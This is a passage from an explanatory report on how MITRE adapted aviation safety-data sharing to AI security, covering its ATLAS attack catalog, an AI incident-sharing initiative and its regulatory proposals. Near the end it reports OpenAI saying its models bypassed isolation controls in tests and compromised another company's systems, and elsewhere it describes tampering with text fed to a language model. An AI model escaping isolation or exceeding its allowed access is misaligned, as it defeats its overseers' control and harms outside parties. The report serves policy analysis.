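| Car safety (PARTS), 2018 | The federal road safety agency and car manufacturers | Studies of how well driver-assistance technology works on real roads |
| Tax fraud, by about 2018 | The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), state revenue departments and the tax industry | Millions of dollars in false refunds prevented |

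MITRE also tested the approach in child welfare, including with San Diego County. MITRE's *Stakeholder Engagement* (2023) describes PARTS as "modeled on the ASIAS program" and its 2022 study of driver assistance as the largest by government and carmakers to that date.

These programs are the best evidence so far that MITRE carries methods from aviation to other sponsors. ASIAS began with the FAA, while the Department of Health and Human Services and the IRS sponsor other MITRE research centers. MITRE reused a way of organizing cooperation, with a neutral analyst, an agreed purpose and anonymized results, and didn't need to move the airlines' data. The savings figures come from MITRE, which doesn't explain how it calculated them.

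The fraud programs are also closer to AI security than ASIAS is, because fraudsters may change their methods once insurers detect them, while a hazard such as a mountain stays the same when airlines learn to avoid it. MITRE therefore already had some experience of sharing data about opponents who adapt.

### ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI

MITRE modeled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalog of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. ATLAS has four main kinds of entry. A tactic is what an attacker wants to achieve at a particular stage, such as acquiring resources or doing damage. A technique is a general way to achieve it. A mitigation is a measure that can prevent a technique from working, and a case study describes a real attack or a realistic exercise. A bank's security team might look up the techniques that threaten its chatbot and check whether it has the matching mitigations.

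In one case study from 2024, unknown attackers spent seven months stealing data and computing power from users of an AI software tool. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) puts the estimated cost to users at almost $1 billion. The mitigations added that year included keeping an inventory of the models and data in a system, and logging who uses the system.

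By July 2026 MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which published Colter and colleagues' work, had announced further techniques, mitigations and case studies for ATLAS. It had also added a way to filter techniques by maturity, which presumably helps users separate attacks that criminals already carry out from those that researchers have only shown to be possible.

A catalog of this kind can't show how often each attack happens, and each organization sees only what happens to its own systems. In IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative*, Christina Liaghati, who manages MITRE's department for trustworthy and secure AI, said that organizations needed more real-world data to decide which risks to deal with first.

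### The AI Incident Sharing initiative

MITRE announced the AI Incident Sharing initiative on October 2, 2024, after two years of exchanging incidents within the ATLAS community (MITRE, 2024). Anyone can submit a report through a public website, and the form has few required fields to make reporting easy. Useful details include the AI components and users affected, what is known about the attacker, and how the incident was detected. MITRE based the format on STIX, a standard for exchanging information about cyber threats, so that security teams can use the reports with tools they already have.

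MITRE then removes identifying and sensitive details and shares the incident with a community of trusted contributors. It considers the reporter's organization for membership in that community but doesn't guarantee it. A company that reports an incident may therefore learn from other companies' incidents in return. Liaghati told IT Brew that anonymity frees companies from worrying about their reputations.

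Colter and colleagues compare the scheme to both ASIAS and CVE, the public list of software vulnerabilities that MITRE runs for the government. They call the scheme a "safe space" for sharing AI incidents. ASIAS is the closer match because the scheme restricts its incident data to members, while CVE is open to everyone. ATLAS provides the public part through case studies that anyone can read.

MITRE didn't say at the launch how many incidents the ATLAS community had already exchanged. If MITRE adds incidents to its assurance lab's knowledge base as planned, its general AI assurance process will use evidence collected through a method that began with airlines.

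### How far the comparison with ASIAS holds

ASIAS collects data from ordinary flights as well as those on which somebody noticed a problem. The AI scheme depends on people noticing an incident, recognizing that AI was involved and deciding to report it. The Washington figures suggest how much such a scheme can miss. Radar-based data showed about 67 encounters a year within 500 feet on two helicopter routes, while the ASIAS search found about 18 pilot reports a year for the whole area. Even if every report had concerned one of those encounters, pilots would have reported only about a quarter of them.

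Continuous data also allow analysts to calculate rates:

rate of an event = number of events ÷ number of flights

ASIAS can estimate both numbers because it covers nearly all airline operations. If reports to the AI scheme doubled in a year, the cause could be more attacks, wider use of AI or greater willingness to report. MITRE would need to know how much members use their AI systems before it could offer them benchmarks like those airlines get.

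The nearest equivalent of flight recorder data would be logs of what people ask AI systems and how the systems answer. Companies may be unwilling to share these logs because they contain customers' secrets. Mwendwa proposes a solution to a similar problem in aviation, where some countries won't send their flight data abroad. A coordinator sends a copy of a machine learning model to each participant, which trains it on its own data and returns only the changes to the model. The coordinator combines the changes, sends out an improved model and repeats the process. AI companies could in principle do the same with their logs. But because the coordinator never sees the raw data, it may not notice that some of the data are wrong or that one large participant dominates the result.

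Aviation reporting programs protect the people who report, but sharing information about a hazard usually doesn't make it worse. Details of a successful attack on an AI system, however, could help someone repeat it, so MITRE has to vet recipients and remove sensitive technical details as well as names. Removing those details can make a report less useful to defenders.

The two schemes also have different members. The 16 collaborators that MITRE named at the launch included Microsoft, Intel, several banks and security companies, and the hospital operator HCA Healthcare. They did not include the FAA or any airline or aircraft manufacturer. Other organizations could still submit reports, but the people shaping the scheme knew more about bank and hospital networks than about aviation. As a partner in ASIAS, the FAA has also committed to airlines that nobody will use their data to punish them.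 No single American regulator could make the same promise to every company that uses AI.

An aviation incident involving AI might fall between the two schemes. Suppose an airline uses a language model to summarize notices to pilots, the official messages about temporary hazards. A notice closes a runway, but the summary lists it as open. The model may have summarized the notice incorrectly, or someone may have tampered with the text before it reached the model, which then summarized the false text accurately.

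The crew would see the same wrong summary in both versions. If they noticed the closure late and broke off their landing, ASIAS might receive the flight data and a pilot's report, and its analysts could look for similar events at other airlines. Those records probably wouldn't include the text the model received, so the analysts couldn't tell the error from the attack. The AI scheme is better suited to the tampering, because its reports can describe the affected system and the attacker, and MITRE could match the case to mitigations in ATLAS. The scheme accepts accidents too, but an airline might not think to send a simple misreading to a group of security specialists.

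To fix the problem, the airline would need to know whether the model had misread a genuine notice or been given one that had been tampered with. After a misreading, it could test the model on similar notices and have a dispatcher check the summaries. After tampering, a better model would not help, and the airline would need a way to confirm that each notice was genuine. It could tell the two cases apart only if it had kept the original notice, the text given to the model and the model's answer.

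Tampering is already a risk for the FAA. In September 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that outsiders could intercept or forge the text messages that the FAA, pilots and others in aviation exchange, including messages that cancel a clearance. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) also criticized the FAA for having no procedures for sharing threat information and reports with non-federal partners outside its established groups. An airline outside those groups that discovered a forged message would have no set FAA procedure for warning others.

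## What does MITRE propose on AI regulation, and what does it take from aviation?

In June 2023, a month after Congress held hearings on AI, five MITRE employees published a plan for regulating it, *A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security*. The five included Charles Clancy, then head of MITRE Labs, and Douglas Robbins and Ozgur Eris, who later helped write up the assurance process. They argued that the agencies that already regulate each industry should also regulate its use of AI. They mentioned aviation only once, as a possible guide to sharing information.

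### Regulating the uses of AI

MITRE divides AI into three kinds, according to the part it plays.

| Kind of AI | Example | Main danger | MITRE's priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A component of a larger system | Face recognition in a photo service | Attackers corrupt the training data or feed the system misleading inputs | Strengthen each industry's existing approach |
| An aid to a person | A language model that helps plan a cyberattack | A criminal does more harm, and faster | Keep records that allow courts to punish the person |
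| An agent acting on its own | Auto-GPT, a program that splits a goal into tasks and pursues them online | It attacks physical systems at great speed | Protect critical infrastructure and make research safe |

The same language model could fall into all three of MITRE's categories. An airline might build it into a maintenance system, a fraudster might use it to write emails, and a programmer might give it a goal to pursue on its own. The categories therefore describe uses of AI, and most of MITRE's proposed rules also depend on how the AI is used.

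MITRE expected people who misuse AI to do more harm in the near term than AI agents acting on their own. It reasoned that an agent would have to break into a power grid through the same weak points as a human hacker, so better defenses would help against both. It opposed limits on research toward human-level general AI but wanted safe environments for it, similar to labs that follow biosafety levels when working with dangerous germs.

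MITRE opposed calls at the time for a single federal agency to license AI. It argued that AI would soon be part of most technology, so a new agency would duplicate the work of regulators that already understood their industries. For example, it said the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could extend its rules for medical software to cover AI. MITRE doesn't explain why it chose the FDA over the FAA, whose research center it runs. The FDA's existing scheme was probably easier to extend, and the FAA didn't publish its AI roadmap until a year later.

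Each regulated industry would also write a plan for applying the NIST AI RMF, or find an alternative if it considered the framework insufficient. In a July 2023 response to the White House, MITRE (2023) suggested legal protection for organizations that had assessed their risks properly, even if one of those risks later caused harm. This would reward careful analysis, but if the standard for "properly" were weak, it could leave injured people without compensation.

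MITRE also rejected limits on access to computing power, which the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with AI risks, had proposed that April. MITRE argued that such limits would be very hard to enforce worldwide, that partial enforcement would help America's adversaries, and that new methods were reducing the need for computing power. The enforcement argument is the strongest. To support the argument about new methods, MITRE cited a 2021 paper on a way to adapt an existing model with less computing power, but the original model must still be trained, which MITRE said costs millions of dollars. Limits could therefore still slow the training of the largest models, though they would miss these adaptations.

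### What comes from aviation, and what from other fields

MITRE wanted regulators to require an assurance case before anyone deploys an AI component. An assurance case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system has certain critical properties in a stated context. For example, a company that builds a camera system to read runway signs might claim that the system misreads fewer than one sign in 100,000 in daylight. The company would present test results as evidence and argue that the tests resemble conditions at real airports. For machine learning, MITRE adds that the case should identify how the system detects conditions outside the stated context, such as fog, and alerts someone.

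MITRE credits this idea to specialists in safety-critical software, a field that covers medical devices, railways and nuclear plants as well as aircraft. DO-178C, the usual guidance for aircraft software, sets objectives for developers but doesn't require such an argument. MITRE also learned from these specialists that accidents in complex software more often come from parts interacting badly than from one part failing, so it wanted regulators to test how AI components work together. One of its main sources on both points is Nancy Leveson of MIT's aeronautics department, so the link to aerospace is indirect.

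ASIAS is the only aviation program that MITRE's proposals draw on directly. MITRE wanted regulators to promote trusted ways of sharing information, so that regulators could connect types of use with the harm that followed and the remedies that worked. After discussing its own catalogs of cyberattacks, MITRE added that ASIAS "may also provide guidelines for how to proceed", but it didn't say which features to copy. Sixteen months later, the AI Incident Sharing initiative put this kind of information sharing into practice, without a regulator in charge.

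### From required plans to "minimal" rules

MITRE's *Assuring AI Security and Safety Through AI Regulation* (July 2024) is a memo with nine recommendations for the winner of that year's presidential election. It is more specific than the 2023 paper about what the government should require. It calls for a mandatory assurance process with the same four steps as MITRE's own, ending in an AI Assurance Plan. MITRE wanted the new administration to begin issuing directives for this process within 100 days.

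Within six months, the president would also order developers to make their systems auditable. Developers would have to disclose their training data and the foundation models (large general-purpose models) they built on.

The memo also supports an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC). Industries such as water, finance and health care already have such centers, which collect and pass on warnings about threats. The AI center would work with a national incident database like ATLAS and cover attacks as well as accidents, including bias and models whose performance gets worse over time.

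A National AI Center of Excellence would coordinate all this, share lessons among sector regulators and do its own research. A network of labs modeled on MITRE's AI Assurance and Discovery Lab would support each sector. According to the government technology news site MeriTalk, the labs would cover seven areas, including health, communications, defense and manufacturing. The memo doesn't mention ASIAS or aviation.

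The next administration wanted fewer rules. In March 2025, MITRE (2025) answered its request for ideas on an AI Action Plan and put speed and adoption first. MITRE called for "minimal, targeted rules", incentives and legal protection for early adopters, and Federal Frontier Labs, where companies, government and universities would work on problems with little commercial appeal. It still supported assurance, but mainly to build confidence and speed up adoption. It also still wanted standards for auditing AI systems, but no longer asked for a presidential order or for disclosure of training data.

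MITRE's recommendations on security changed less. It again recommended ATLAS and incident sharing between competitors, and it added a call for a national plan to recover from attacks that target or use AI. It also mentioned its "proven methods" for getting rivals to cooperate. That description fits ASIAS well, but MITRE didn't name the program there.

The request partly explains the shift. According to MITRE's summary (2025), the White House wanted a plan that would keep unnecessarily burdensome requirements from hampering private companies. Later that spring, in comments on the government's AI research plan, MITRE (2025) again proposed large national research challenges, including one in biotechnology.

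### Who oversees a model that every industry uses?

Sector regulators are good at judging the consequences of AI errors. If a language model gets one date in a hundred wrong, a marketing department may not care, but an airline that uses the model to track inspections should. The FAA can ask whether a mechanic would catch the mistake, while a general AI agency would have to learn what to ask in every industry.

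The FAA's authority, however, covers the airline and the aircraft maker. The agency doesn't oversee a company that trains a general model and sells access to thousands of customers, few of them in aviation. That company might change the model overnight. An airline could repeat its own tests, but it couldn't see what had changed in training. Hospitals and banks would be testing the same model separately, and they and the airline might all miss the same flaw.

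MITRE could have used aviation's approach to shared parts here. The FAA certifies an engine design separately, then examines its installation in each type of aircraft. Similarly, one body could examine a general AI model while the FAA, the FDA and others examined its uses. The comparison isn't perfect, because engineers know what an engine is for. Robbins and colleagues doubted that anyone could usefully assure AI in general, and they are probably right when it comes to a model's fitness for a purpose nobody has chosen yet.

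Their objection is weaker for dangerous abilities, because a model that can break into hospital networks threatens hospitals whether or not any hospital uses it. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (2026), OpenAI said that in July 2026 its models had bypassed isolation controls during internal tests and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. No regulated industry was using those models for this work, so a sector regulator would have had no reason to examine them beforehand. MITRE's 2023 judgment that agents were a more distant danger may have been reasonable then, but it is now out of date.

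ARI (2026), an AI policy group, proposes going further and overseeing developers instead of individual models, because a system's abilities also depend on the software around the model and the computing power behind it. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, covered another proposal, which would make AI a critical infrastructure sector of its own, led by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security.

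MITRE's proposals partly fill the gap. If every developer had to name the foundation model its product uses, a regulator that found a flaw in one model could warn everyone who had built on it, much as the FAA can alert all operators of a faulty engine. The national center could pass the warning between sectors. But a list of training data won't show whether a model can hack a power station, and MITRE didn't propose giving the center power to test models before release or to delay their release. The 2024 memo recommends continuous simulated attacks on commercial AI systems, as part of a program to understand foreign adversaries. To oversee the models themselves, the government would need to extend that testing to cover models' capabilities, and to decide who acts on the results.

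### MITRE's stake in its advice

MITRE recommended its own four-step process, a database like its ATLAS, and labs modeled on its own. In 2025 it also suggested placing some government computing clusters at FFRDCs. In both the 2024 memo and the 2025 response, MITRE says it can be objective because it has no owners, sells no products, doesn't compete with industry, and isn't allowed to lobby.

These restrictions matter because nobody at MITRE can sell shares after a favorable rule, whereas a vendor of assurance software would have a much clearer conflict of interest. But MITRE still needs government work to pay its staff, and its proposals would create more of the kind of work it does. In December 2025, MITRE (2025) announced that it would operate two new AI centers for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, one for manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from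 cyberattacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST, MITRE Partner on $20m AI Centers For Manufacturing and Cybersecurity* put the investment at $20 million, less than 1 percent of the roughly $2.4 billion a year that MITRE's six FFRDCs receive. The investment doesn't show that MITRE shaped its advice to win the work, and MITRE may have made these proposals partly because people tend to recommend what they know.

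Political dependence is harder to rule out. MITRE says it works under no political pressure, but nearly all its income comes from federal agencies, and within eight months it went from requesting a presidential order on auditing to requesting minimal rules. The government had changed its question, which may fully explain the shift. Still, an organization without shareholders can want to please its sponsors. MITRE's recommendations would be more credible if outside researchers compared the four-step process with competing ones.

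### What the government has done since

The AI-ISAC has come closest to adoption. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the Department of Homeland Security and two other offices to create one, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026, a CISA official said the plan for the center was still a "pre-decisional memo" with no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). MITRE's 2024 memo had already called the AI-ISAC "recently established", but it probably referred to a different or earlier effort. MITRE's influence on the AI Action Plan is hard to trace, partly because its 2025 response allowed the government to reuse the text without attribution.

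The two centers MITRE runs for NIST resemble the sector labs it has proposed, but they are far from a national network. They serve only manufacturing and critical infrastructure, and they also aim to speed up AI adoption.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement.

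Under the order, national security agencies test a model before anyone knows all its uses, which differs from MITRE's 2023 approach. But the tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model could pass them and still misread a runway closure. The order gives no particular role to the FAA or the FDA, and it doesn't require assurance plans, audit records or disclosure of training data. It does create a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of fixes. The clearinghouse overlaps with the AI-ISAC but wouldn't necessarily cover an AI system that fails by accident.

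A fellow at the Federation of American Scientists has proposed that FFRDCs, including MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, run this testing. In FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), the fellow objects that the NSA both helps set the tests and decides which models meet the threshold. Under the proposal, the FFRDCs would run the tests instead, at an estimated cost of $30 million to $75 million in the first year, and the NSA would keep the final decision. The fellow argues that these centers are independent because AI developers don't fund them. That is a good answer to worries about industry influence, but a weaker check on the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, the sponsor of MITRE's center.

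In October 2026 the president named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead...*). MITRE had recommended a task force in 2024 to propose updates to regulations, but this one coordinates federal AI efforts more broadly. CISA has no visible part in it (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*), although CISA's parent department is supposed to lead the AI-ISAC.

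At a meeting on November 12, the task force discussed standards for how developers report safety incidents, and ways for banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reported no decision. A 2015 law shields companies from liability when they share certain information about cyber threats, but it is due to expire on December 11, 2026. Without that law, the government would find it harder to offer AI companies the kind of protection that airlines have under ASIAS.
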